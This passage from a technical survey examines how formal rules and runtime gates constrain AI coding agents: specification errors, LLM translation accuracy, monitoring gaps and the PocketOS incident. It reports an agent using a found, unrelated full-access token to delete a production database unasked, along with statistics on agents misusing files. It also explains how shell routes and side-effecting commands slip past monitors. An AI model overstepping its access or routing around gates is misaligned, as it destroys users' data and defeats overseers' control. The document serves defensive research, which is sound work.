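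Agent-C's gate and scoring, by contrast, use the same policy. Searching for an invented name and finding nobody doesn't break that policy, but the agent still can't open an order, because the order must belong to a customer it has found. Agent-C's safe success rate would probably have been lower if Kamath and colleagues had used the other study's audit.

The audit also seems strict, or at least hard to reconcile with the examples. Sah and colleagues present one session as a successful recovery. GPT-OSS-20B tried to refund a flight that was no longer refundable, the verifier blocked the refund, and the agent then explained the policy and passed the customer to a human. The benchmark scored this as a success, but their results show no safe successes for that model, verifier and set of tasks. Either the audit found a fault in the session that the paper doesn't mention, or the example comes from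 a different run.

Results also depend on the kind of verifier. A language model judges each call afresh and can wrongly allow or block it. This weakness appears in the SOPBench and DynaGuard results, where using a second language model as judge cut success on permitted tasks to 24% in one case and safe success to 9.6% in the other. A program that computes its verdict from the trace gives the same verdict for the same trace, but it still depends on good rules.

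The agents in the tax study were also small, and Sah and colleagues leave open whether much larger models would give the same results. Their agents failed to find a safe alternative after nearly 85% of interventions. Size alone can't explain these failures, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than either of their models and reached a safe success rate of 42.1% on the same retail tasks with Agent-C. The simulated customers may also have contributed, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 played them in the Agent-C experiments and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B played them in the tax study.

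Letting a proposal through after three rejections would be a serious flaw in a real gate, but it hardly affected this study's results because it happened in only 28 sessions. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results counting those sessions as failures, the number of successes fell by only one.

A direct test would repeat the tax study with the same audit, but add a deterministic gate that enforces a rule against invented identifiers. Sah and colleagues propose such a rule, under which software would reject any identifier that had not appeared earlier in the session. If safe success then rose well above 5%, the original verifier and its instructions would explain the low figure. If it stayed low, these agents can't do the work within the rules.

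### How certain is the evidence?

In their review, Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for the field's nine principal claims using GRADE, a scheme from medicine for rating how much a finding can be trusted. They rated the certainty of two claims "moderate" and the other seven "very low", the lowest grade, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of those seven claims rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

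The review calls the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in the literature, but says it rests on a single study and needs independent replication. It attributes the low safe success rate to agents finding other unsafe routes after the verifier blocked the direct one. That explanation is doubtful, because agents without a verifier did no better.

One person did the review's original screening of studies, and a later check found ten eligible papers that the search had missed. The review also repeats the utility figures from the version of the Agent-C abstract that doesn't match the detailed results. For GPT-5, it gives a rise from 66.1% to 70.6%, whereas the ICLR abstract gives 61.0% to 64.3%.

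Its search ended in May 2026, before the papers on ContrAgent, AgentLTL and Boundary Contracts appeared. These papers add new benchmarks and newer models, but they would probably not raise the grades much, because the people who built each system also tested it.

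## Does the formal rule say what its author meant?

Suppose a manager tells a team that its coding agent must not "touch production", and three engineers each turn the sentence into a formula. As well as write_prod, they use these predicates:

- **read_prod:** the call reads a file under /prod.
- **write_shared:** the call writes to config/shared.yaml. This file is outside /prod, but production loads it, and so does staging, the copy of the service on which the team tries out releases.
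- **emergency** and **resolved:** a human declares an emergency, or declares it over.

Their formulas are:

- **A:** G ¬write_prod
- **B:** G ¬(read_prod ∨ write_prod ∨ write_shared)
- **C:** G((write_prod ∨ write_shared) → (¬resolved S emergency))

Formula A is R1. The second engineer took "touch" literally, so B also forbids reading. The third was thinking of customers, so C protects every file that affects production but lets the agent make repairs during an emergency. The following session separates the three:

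| Step | Tool call | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read(/prod/logs/billing.log) | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| 2 | write(config/shared.yaml, a shorter timeout) | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3 | ask_human("Billing is down. Is this an emergency?"), who answers "yes" | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 4 | write(/prod/billing.env, the fix) | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

A session with only steps 1 and 2 would satisfy only A, and a session with only steps 3 and 4 would satisfy only C. B is stricter than both, because it forbids every write that they restrict. Software can't work out which formula is right, since all three are well formed, satisfiable and enforceable. The engineers have to ask the manager, and they will only think to ask if they notice that they disagree. An engineer working alone would probably have written A without asking.

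Plainer sentences can be ambiguous too. "Tell a human when the tests fail" could mean after every failing run, or only when the tests go from passing to failing. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) had a similar problem with the phrase "Blue will turn on" in *Little Tricky Logic*, a study of how people understand linear temporal logic. They meant that a blue light is on now or later, but some people wrote a formula that required the light to be off first. The researchers accepted this as a reasonable reading and reworded their questions.

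### How often people write the wrong formula

Most of the errors in that study were unrelated to ambiguity. Greenman and colleagues surveyed 90 students to collect questions and likely misconceptions, then tested three more groups. Participants translated short English sentences about coloured lights or a toy locomotive into formulas, and short formulas into English.

| Participants | Wrong answers, English to formula | Wrong answers, formula to English |
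|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

The researchers had all met the logic before, and 22 of them worked at least partly in formal methods.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G. Without its G, R2 becomes

deploy → (¬edit S approve)

which concerns only step 1. Any session that starts by reading a file satisfies it, however much unapproved code the agent deploys later.

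Another mistake caught researchers as well as students. Asked to write that a light is on exactly once, they wrote that at some point it is on and afterwards stays off. For deployments on a finite trace, that is

F(deploy ∧ WX G ¬deploy)

The formula also allows the agent to deploy earlier. Every session with at least one deployment satisfies it, because no deployment follows the last one. A correct version is ¬deploy U (deploy ∧ WX G ¬deploy).

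Finite traces bring errors of their own, as Greenman and colleagues (2024) found in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Take a rule that after each status report the agent must do something else for one step and then report again:

G(report → X(¬report ∧ X report))

The rule requires every report to be followed by another two steps later. This is a sensible heartbeat on an infinite trace, but no finite session that contains a report can satisfy it. Seven answers about a formula of this shape missed this problem. One person said the trace needed at least three steps, but no finite length would have been enough.

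In that second study, students on a course about finite-trace logic got 21% to 25% of their formulas wrong. Experts at a symposium on the same logic got 34% wrong, although they were short of time and didn't all answer the same questions. Students new to temporal logic, who used the infinite-trace version, got 63% to 66% wrong.

None of these people had a solver to check their answers against, and an engineer with one might do better. But the sentences were much simpler than a typical company policy. Training may also help. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated tutor based on these misconceptions.

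### Rules that never apply

A rule of the form "if A happens, then B must hold" is true whenever A doesn't happen, and logicians then say it holds vacuously. R2 holds vacuously in a session without deployments, which is harmless. But a rule whose trigger can never occur is a problem, because it passes every session and its results look like perfect compliance.

Suppose someone formalises "if the agent edits and deploys, a human must have approved" as

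G((edit ∧ deploy) → (true S approve))

In English, "edits and deploys" means one and then the other, but the formula requires both to be true at the same step. Each step contains only one call, so the trigger is always false. Some students and researchers in the 2022 study made this "and then" mistake. The trigger is also always false if a tool has been renamed and the predicate still checks for the old name.

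A solver can test for a dead trigger by searching for a trace that satisfies the rule and contains the trigger at least once. For R2, it might return edit, approve, deploy. For the rule above, it finds no such trace once we add the constraint that each step has one call. It also finds none for the heartbeat rule, since no finite session can contain a report and satisfy that rule. Teams can run a similar check on their logs by counting how often each trigger fired last month. A count of zero doesn't prove there is a mistake, but someone should be able to explain it.

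This test misses rules whose trigger occurs at the wrong times. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six language models to formalise a requirement that permitted manual override except under two conditions. The equivalent for a coding agent would be "deployments are allowed except during a release freeze", which a model might turn into

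G(¬freeze → deploy_permitted)

The trigger is true on every ordinary day, so a vacuity test finds nothing wrong. But during a freeze the trigger is false and the formula requires nothing, even though the rule was written for freezes. The team needed G(freeze → ¬deploy). Only 17% of the models' attempts at the original requirement were correct.

### When a language model writes the rule

The lowest accuracy figure for machine translation comes from Dantas and colleagues, who report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. They therefore call specification the field's bottleneck. But the target language was PDDL, which describes actions and goals to a planning program, so the figure is indirect evidence about rules such as R2. It also shouldn't be read as a measure of current models' error rate.

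Some other figures are old. Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, tested how well models translate natural language into temporal logic with past operators, the kind that suits R2. GPT-3.5 got 10% of 30 sentences right when its prompt explained the operators but gave no examples. After training on 570 sentence-formula pairs, it got 30% right. Past operators are rarer than future operators in the text that models learn from, and GPT-4 gave wrong definitions for some of them. The 2026 tests below all use future operators, so they don't show how much translation into past operators has improved.

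Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write AgentSpec rules. For household agents, the rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so nearly everything they flagged was hazardous, but they missed about 29% of the hazards. The rules also identified 87.26% of risky code and prevented law-breaking in 5 of 8 driving scenarios. Missed hazards are easy to overlook, because an agent under loose rules works smoothly and nobody complains.

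The test by Kamath and colleagues went better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C rules, and Qwen3-8B then worked under them. Compliance and the safe success rate were the same as with hand-written rules. The generated rules mainly added checks that the rules for other tools already covered. This is encouraging, but the agent faced only ordinary customers, so a mistake that matters only when someone attempts fraud would not have changed either number. The policy was also written for an agent with known tools, which leaves less to interpret than an instruction like "don't touch production".

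Newcomb and Ochoa had models translate 15 requirements from real software documents into formulas, with five attempts at each, and judged all 450 results by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Difficulty didn't follow the apparent complexity of the text. All the models translated one long requirement perfectly because its wording already matched the structure of an "until" formula, but most of them failed on short sentences about permissions and exceptions.

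The most recent results, from November 2026, are in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* by Schön, Banse and colleagues. They ran two current models once each on three benchmarks and used software to test whether each formula the models produced was equivalent to a reference formula.

| Sentences | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions for a robot that visits places and carries objects | 91.0% | 88.5% |
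| 1,992 sentences about colours, with nested temporal operators | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% |

Current models are good at commands that follow familiar patterns but still get about a quarter of the nested formulas wrong. If agent rules are comparable, a set of 40 would contain about one wrong rule at the mine rover's accuracy and about ten at the accuracy for nested formulas. Agent rules may well be harder, because Schön and colleagues gave the models the list of predicates in advance, and the three engineers differed in which predicates they chose.

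### Ways to check a rule, and what they miss

A second person or model can translate the formula back into prose for the author to read. Schön and colleagues used an automatic version of this to clean their training data. Claude Opus 5.5 paraphrased each sentence, and a separate call that saw only the paraphrase and the colour names translated it into a formula. They kept the 7,488 of 7,780 paraphrases for which this formula was equivalent to the original formula.

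A round trip like this catches a change in meaning during translation, but not a misreading at the start. Formula A becomes "never write under /prod", which becomes formula A again, and config/shared.yaml is still unprotected. Smooth prose can also hide an error. The formula ¬deploy U approve naturally becomes "the agent does not deploy until a human approves", but U also requires the approval to happen eventually. The formula therefore fails a session in which the agent fixes a typo, deploys nothing and gets no approval. In the 2022 study, half of the 57 students and 9 of the later 11 misunderstood "until" in this way when reading formulas. A useful back-translation has to state such consequences, not just replace the symbols with English words.

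A rule's author can instead look at short example sessions, called traces, and mark each as acceptable or not. People seem to be much better at judging traces than at writing formulas. In Greenman and colleagues' second study, students who knew finite-trace logic misjudged whether a trace satisfied a formula only 2% to 3% of the time, and experts 8%. A rule's author has an easier task, because they compare the trace with what they want and don't need to know any logic.

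A solver can generate the examples. Given formulas A and C, it searches for a trace that satisfies A ∧ ¬C, which A allows and C forbids. The result might be a single write to config/shared.yaml. If the manager says that this write should be forbidden, the team rejects A. The team can keep the marked traces as tests and rerun them whenever someone changes the rule.

The team can also test the examples by replacing ¬edit S approve in R2 with true S approve, which accepts any earlier approval. If every example still gets the same verdict, none of them contains an edit between an approval and a deployment, and the team hasn't tested the part of R2 that matters most. Even good examples can settle only the questions that come from a person or a candidate formula. If all three engineers had forgotten the shared file, the solver would never have produced a trace with it.

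**A fixed vocabulary.** Newcomb and Ochoa found 29 badly formulated predicates among the models' errors, for instance ones that packed several conditions together. They suggest giving the model its predicates in advance. Schön and colleagues go further with a small model that doesn't write formulas freely. On two of the benchmarks it answers fixed questions about the sentence, such as whether there is a place the robot must avoid, and software assembles the formula from the answers. The result is always well formed, but it can only be right if the intended formula is one that the system is able to produce. If E stands for that condition, then

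P(correct) = P(E) × P(correct given E) ≤ P(E)

On the first benchmark, the questions covered 674 of the 678 reference formulas, so P(E) was about 99.4%. Accuracy was 80.0%, so most errors were not caused by gaps in the questions' coverage.

P(E) could be far lower for a coding agent. If the vocabulary has no predicate for shared configuration, even a perfect translator will turn "don't touch production" into something like formula A, and nothing in the output will show that part of the meaning is missing.

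**Checks for rules that are too loose or too strict.** A solver can find dead triggers and rules that no trace satisfies or that no trace violates. These checks cost little and catch real mistakes, including the heartbeat rule. Passing them is weak evidence that a rule is right, though. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator whose formulas were syntactically correct, satisfiable and non-trivial in 86.2% of cases. Only 27.8% had the intended meaning. At least 58% of all its formulas therefore passed every check and were still wrong. (The translators it was compared with were older and did worse, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 15.4%.)

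Replaying old sessions against a new rule is a different kind of check. If the rule rejects many sessions that everyone was happy with, it is probably too strict. If it rejects none, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may not have done the forbidden thing in those sessions.

### The rule that nobody wrote

Suppose the agent copies the customer list to a public website. This breaks none of the rules R1 to R4, because the agent writes nothing under /prod, deploys nothing, deletes nothing and makes no temporary change. The team would have forbidden the copying if anyone had thought of it.

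No consistency check can detect that an author forgot to write a rule. Suppose two teams have the same four rules, none of which forbids the agent from publishing files. One team is happy for its agent to publish them, while the other forgot to forbid it. A solver has to give both teams the same answer, because it receives the same four formulas from each and has no information about what either team wants.

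Smaller omissions are easier to find. The most common error in Newcomb and Ochoa's test, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. One requirement was that only the user who started a call could talk and that the others could only listen, but many formulas covered only one of these two conditions. A reviewer can catch this error by matching each phrase of the requirement to part of the formula. This check can't find situations that the policy itself doesn't cover, because there is no phrase to match.

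The team can instead start from the agent's abilities and ask, for each tool and each kind of argument it accepts, which rule limits it. This would have exposed a tool that can send data to any address, since none of the four rules mentions it. The team can also have a language model invent sessions that satisfy every rule but still do damage, and have a human judge them. Both methods find some gaps, but neither can show that none are left. Even the contracts that Xiao and colleagues compiled from explicit procedures had gaps.

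A team can also change what happens when it forgets to write a rule. If the system refuses actions by default, as Cedar does, a forgotten rule usually blocks a task, and the team learns of the gap when someone complains. This works only for actions that the permissions leave out. If the permissions only list files and tools, an agent allowed to edit src/billing.py can still remove the check that stops the company from charging customers twice.

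## Does the monitor see everything the agent changes?

A team can write exactly the rule it wants and still get no protection, because a gate, like a permission list, checks an action's text, meaning the tool's name and arguments. The action's effect is what it changes in files, databases and services. That effect is obvious from the text of write(/prod/billing.env, the fix), but not from the text of many other calls.

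A monitor can miss a change when the same resource has several names. A file under /prod may also have a relative path, or a link in another folder may point to it. A gate that resolves every path to the actual file before evaluating write_prod handles these cases. But if the agent's machine has a shared drive at /mnt/shared and the production server mounts the same drive as /prod, resolving the path doesn't show that a write to /mnt/shared changes production files.

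A command can also change things that its text doesn't mention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine build command in a project with a malicious dependency. During the build, the dependency's script reads the user's private key and alters settings outside the project. A person asked to approve the command sees only an ordinary build in the prompt.

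Either way, the gate makes a grounding error, meaning it gives a predicate the wrong truth value. The monitor then applies a good rule to a false description of the session. Errors in the other direction, such as treating /home/products as production, block harmless work, so somebody usually notices them.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder told the story the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, gave its own account a few days later (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).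 The two agree on the main events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway.
2. It found an access token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.
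3. It sent Railway's API a single request, containing the operation volumeDelete and the volume's ID. The API carried out the request at once, without asking for confirmation.
4. The volume held the production database. The volume's backups disappeared too, as Railway's *Backups* page warns: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

Crane said it took nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old, and on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

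The data still existed. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and said it took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume ID. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the mistake is easy to make. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in a specific environment. The agent's request contained a volume ID but no environment, so a request to delete a volume full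 of test data would have looked the same.

The two accounts disagree about whether Railway tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that customers could already create, including one for a single project and environment, but concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. None of the ordinary token types Abdelwahab describes is limited to particular operations, so Crane may have had no simple way to create a token only for domains.

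### Testing R1 against the deletion

If PocketOS had run its agent behind a gate that enforced the four rules, the gate would have received a call to run a shell command that contained a web request.

| Rule | What the gate would have computed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | write_prod is false, because the call isn't a write to a path under /prod | allowed |
| R2 | deploy is false | allowed |
| R3 | temp is false | allowed |
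| R4 | at most one deletion so far | allowed |

R1 was surely meant to protect production, but it fails here because production's data was on a volume that had an ID and no path under /prod.

The agent's written instructions had the same weakness. The rule it quoted to Crane forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them, and deleting a volume is not a git command. The agent's explanation treated the rule as covering the deletion anyway, as a human reader would, but a predicate built from the rule's wording would not cover it.

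R4 has a related problem, because it doesn't specify what counts as one deletion. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code had allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. If an agent does this with one command, a gate that counts calls records one deletion. A team that cares about lost files has to count files, but the text of the call may not show how many files it will delete.

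A rule that would have caught the PocketOS deletion has to be about the resource:

∀v G(destroy(v) → ¬prod(v))

Here destroy(v) is true if a call deletes volume v by any route, and prod(v) is true if a production service keeps data on v. The formula is no harder than R1, but the predicates are difficult to evaluate because the gate would have needed information that wasn't in the call.

To evaluate destroy(v), the monitor would have had to recognise this shell command as a request to delete a volume. That is much easier if the agent can access Railway only through a dedicated tool, delete_volume(v). To evaluate prod(v), the monitor would have had to query Railway for the environments that used the volume. It would also have had to account for the fact that deleting a volume deletes its backups, since a volume with no live data may hold the only copy of last month's data.

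Railway's answer also has to remain true until the deletion happens, just as the code fingerprint in Agent-C's version of R2 has to stay valid until the deployment. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, treats changes between a check and the action that follows as a separate problem. Here the provider can avoid it by checking the volume's use as part of the deletion.

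There is one more trap, which is what the gate does when Railway doesn't answer. If "no answer" counts as prod(v) being false, a network fault switches the rule off. A safer version is

∀v G(destroy(v) → confirmed_test(v))

where confirmed_test(v) is true only if Railway has just reported that every environment using v is a test environment. With complete information and only two kinds of environment, the formulas forbid the same deletions. They differ when the gate lacks information, and then the second one refuses the call and the agent has to ask a human.

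Another team's agent got the environment wrong, as PocketOS's did. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for the test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. An instruction such as "never touch production" is not much use in such a case, because an agent that has mixed up the two databases can break the rule while trying to follow it.

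### One action, two routes

The proof that a correct gate is enough assumed complete mediation, meaning that the agent has no route around the gate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes complete mediation as crucial but difficult, because agents' tools range from simple commands to powerful shells and the interfaces of many services. Mediation had at least two gaps at PocketOS. First, the agent could reach Railway from the shell with a token it had found, so a check on its file tools would have made no difference. Second, Railway had a safeguard on only one of the routes to a deletion. Customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but the API deleted it immediately.

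That second gap had already affected a customer eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that volumeDelete was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

Railway has since added the delay to the API. By August the delay was strict enough to annoy people. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer who wanted to delete a volume learned that nobody could shorten the wait. That seems a minor drawback, because the delay doesn't depend on recognising an agent, reading its instructions or judging its intentions, and it would have made the PocketOS deletion only a nuisance.

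*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) explains why complete mediation is harder for agents than for ordinary programs. A program can reach the operating system's kernel only through system calls, and a published standard specifies their side effects. An agent's tools are described in natural language, and nobody declares their side effects. An agent may read "clean up old records" as permission for a bulk deletion. The paper proposes that the platform classify every call as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and require higher authorisation for irreversible ones. In the Railway case, the same deletion was reversible from the dashboard but irreversible from the API, so the classification has to depend on the route as well as the action.

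A team can start from the resource instead of the tool. For the production database, it would list every route through which the agent could change the data: file tools, shell commands, scripts, stored tokens and other agents. The team then has to add a check to each route or close it. Closing a route is often simpler. If only the gate holds the Railway token, the agent has to go through the gate to use it.

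### What 290 reports of misuse have in common

PocketOS is a single, dramatic case. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports cover 13 agent frameworks (the software around the model that runs its tool calls) and consist of 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact.

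Of the incidents and attacks, 44% involved writing or overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. In reports that included the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In cases where the user's ability to recover was known, 40% of users could not fully recover.

Zhong and colleagues also sorted the causes. One report can have several, so the counts overlap.

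| Cause | Reports out of 290 |
|---|---|
| **The model** | **168** |
| took a wrong action | 130 |
| did not follow an instruction | 56 |
| followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |
| **The framework** | **218** |
| guardrails failed | 147 |
| policy was too rigid | 130 |
| **The user's review** | **105** |
| approved everything automatically | 80 |
| received an uninformative prompt | 31 |

The 147 guardrail failures are mostly failures of mediation or grounding. In 77 reports, a policy on the agent's built-in file tools did not extend to its shell commands. In 52, a filter checked a command's text, which did not reliably indicate the command's effect. Rashidi's survey likewise reports that many deployed command deny-lists are fragile. The remaining failures involve sandboxes (41 reports), which blocked legitimate work such as running test suites or left files inside the sandbox unprotected.

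The 130 reports of rigid policy are a reason not to respond to these problems with stricter rules. Nobody can fully predict which files a task will need, so a fixed policy can block the work, and people then turn it off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These numbers can't show how often agents misuse files, because the study didn't count sessions without incidents. It is better evidence of how guardrails fail. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Gemini in 32, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each one and where they complain. An agent also did much of the labelling, starting from 100 reports that the researchers had analysed by hand, and the researchers reviewed its output.

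### Staging changes in the filesystem

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the check belongs in the filesystem, where it can catch changes to files whatever command makes them. Their system, YoloFS, places a layer between the agent's commands and the real files. Every command the agent runs accesses the disk only through this layer, so mediation is complete for files.

Like Cordon, YoloFS lets the agent work on a shadow copy and leaves the real files unchanged until the end. The user then reviews the changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them; the agent can't commit them itself.

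YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command by default and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned versions, so the agent can undo that too, and the user can find out what happened.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo the agent's reading of a secret. YoloFS therefore controls access to sensitive files in advance, with a rule for each path: allow, ask, ask before writing, read-only or deny. When a command tries to open a file marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the command until the user decides about that file. The user can save the decision as a lasting rule, so the policy adapts to the task, but the agent can't change the rules.

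The main experiment had 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. For example, a formatter deleted documentation and a code checker deleted source files. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 of the tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 without being told to look for it, because it had a list of what had changed and a way to reverse the changes.

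In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the job. One script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent mentioned the deletion but treated it as normal for a deployment. YoloFS still held the changes back, so a user could have rejected them, but it is less clear whether a user would have. No real users took part, and the projects had 10 to 41 lines of code. Someone with 300 changed files to review might commit them without checking each one.

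On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and averaged 0.4 interruptions per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 without it. The tasks were single operations such as copying or deleting a file, so these results are weak evidence about long sessions.

For the coding agent's rules, staging helps most with R3 and R4. At the end of a session, software can compare config/debug.yaml with the original to determine whether the agent has restored it, even if a script made the change. It can also count the missing files, which is a better way to check R4 than counting calls. R1 becomes a read-only rule on /prod. R2 still needs the session's trace, because the filesystem records the edits but not the human's approval.

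YoloFS would have staged nothing at PocketOS, because the request changed no local file. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and cloud services could use the same three principles (show the effects, make them reversible, and control the irreversible ones), but YoloFS covers only files. Its access rules might have helped earlier if someone had marked the file containing the token as off limits.

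### What each layer can check

| Place of enforcement | Information available | Missing context | What it would have received at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | tool, arguments, earlier calls, approvals | what a program does once it has started | a shell command containing a web request |
| Operating system | programs started, files opened, network connections | the task, the approvals, the tool call responsible | an encrypted connection to Railway |
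| Filesystem | changes to files, whatever command makes them | approvals, and anything outside the files | an attempt to read the file with the token |
| Cloud service | the resource, its environments, its backups, the token | the task, and whether anyone wanted the deletion | a valid request to delete one volume |

The gate on tool calls is the natural place to check R2 because it is the only place where the trace contains both the edit and the approval. But according to *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces agents' policies in the operating system, checks on tool calls cover only the requests that pass through the agent's framework, not what a tool does once it is running.

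The operating system, by contrast, can stop a program from opening a file, even if the program is a script that another script started, but it has no record of why the program tried. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a write based on sound reasoning and a write caused by a poisoned memory entry are identical at this level. R2 is hard to enforce there for the same reason, because a deployment looks the same with or without an approval. *ActPlane* found that 95% of policies relating several events depend on context. It also notes that operating system mechanisms return opaque errors, which confuse the agent. A gate could instead tell the agent to ask a human first.

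Only the cloud service, of all the places in the table, already had the decisive information about which environments used the volume, but it had no information about the agent's task. Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from a person's command line or an automated build. Railway can't refuse all deletions, because customers do delete production volumes on purpose, so a delay or human confirmation makes more sense than a ban.

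The service also sees only changes made at its own level. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had deleted tables inside a database and asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS got. The reply called these "two very different scenarios". Deleting a volume is an event in Railway's infrastructure, and Railway has safeguards for it. A command inside the database leaves the volume in place, so the delay on deleting volumes does not apply.

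Some teams have moved their protection to the cloud service after an accident. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev's agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a course platform, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Grigorev responded with safeguards outside the agent: more backups, daily restore tests, and deletion protection in AWS and in Terraform, the tool that managed the infrastructure.

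Several research systems try to combine layers. *AgentKernel* first checks a tool call against the agent's identity and the origin of its inputs. From this it computes a list of permitted system calls and installs it in the operating system's kernel before the tool starts. The restriction is therefore based on the context of the tool call, and it applies to every program the tool launches. *ClawLess* (2026) similarly compiles a formal policy into rules on system calls. It runs the agent's scripts in a sandbox with only some of the agent's own permissions, so nobody has to predict what a script will do.

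The weak point of this approach is translating rules between the levels. "Never write under /prod" translates well into rules on opening files, but "Never delete a volume that production uses" translates poorly because, at the operating-system level, the deletion appears only as a connection to an address that the agent may also need for harmless requests.

*AgentSight* (2025) records the agent's system calls and its exchanges with its model, which contain its stated intentions. These records can show afterwards which request led to which effect, but if the first sign of a deletion is a log entry, the monitor is too late to prevent it.

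Matching the two records is also error-prone when several agents work on one machine. *ExecWeave* (2026) warns that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit "unknown", because it blames one agent for what another did. The rule that production may change as long as the agent didn't change it, □[prod' ≠ prod → actor' ≠ "agent"]_vars, depends on correct attribution. If "actor" can also be "unknown", the formula allows every change whose actor is unknown. To stop such changes, a team has to require actor' = "colleague" instead, but the gate will then sometimes refuse a colleague's change because the records don't show who made it.

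## How far does a proof about the specification hold for the deployed system?

The proof that a correct gate enforces R2 is about an automaton with two states, "approved" and "not approved". The gate a team installs is a program running on a computer, with a configuration file and a network connection. The proof applies to that program only if the program behaves like the automaton.

Let M be the model in the proof and S the running system. The proof establishes that every trace of M satisfies the rule. It carries over to S if every trace that S can produce is also a trace of M:

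traces(S) ⊆ traces(M)

A team can also prove part of the match between the deployed system and the specification, for example by verifying the gate's code, but the rest depends on assumptions about the hardware and the environment.

Suppose the gate keeps R4's count in memory and crashes after the agent's fifth deletion. When it restarts, the count is 0 and the agent can delete five more files. The model has no restarts, so it doesn't contain this trace. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the session. The same crash does no harm under R2. R2's bit also restarts at 0, which means "not approved", so the agent has to ask again.

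### What a proof takes on trust

Engineers call the parts that a proof relies on the trusted computing base. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, include in it the specification, the verification tools, and the libraries, operating system and hardware on which the program runs. Mistaken specifications came up earlier. For a verified R2 gate, the other trusted parts would be:

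| Trusted part | What the proof assumes | How R2 could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or solver | it accepts only valid proofs | it accepts a faulty proof that the gate's code matches the automaton |
| Compiler and language runtime | the machine code behaves as the source code specifies | the compiled gate skips the line that cancels an approval after an edit |
| Operating system | only the gate can change the gate's memory | another program sets the approval bit to 1 |
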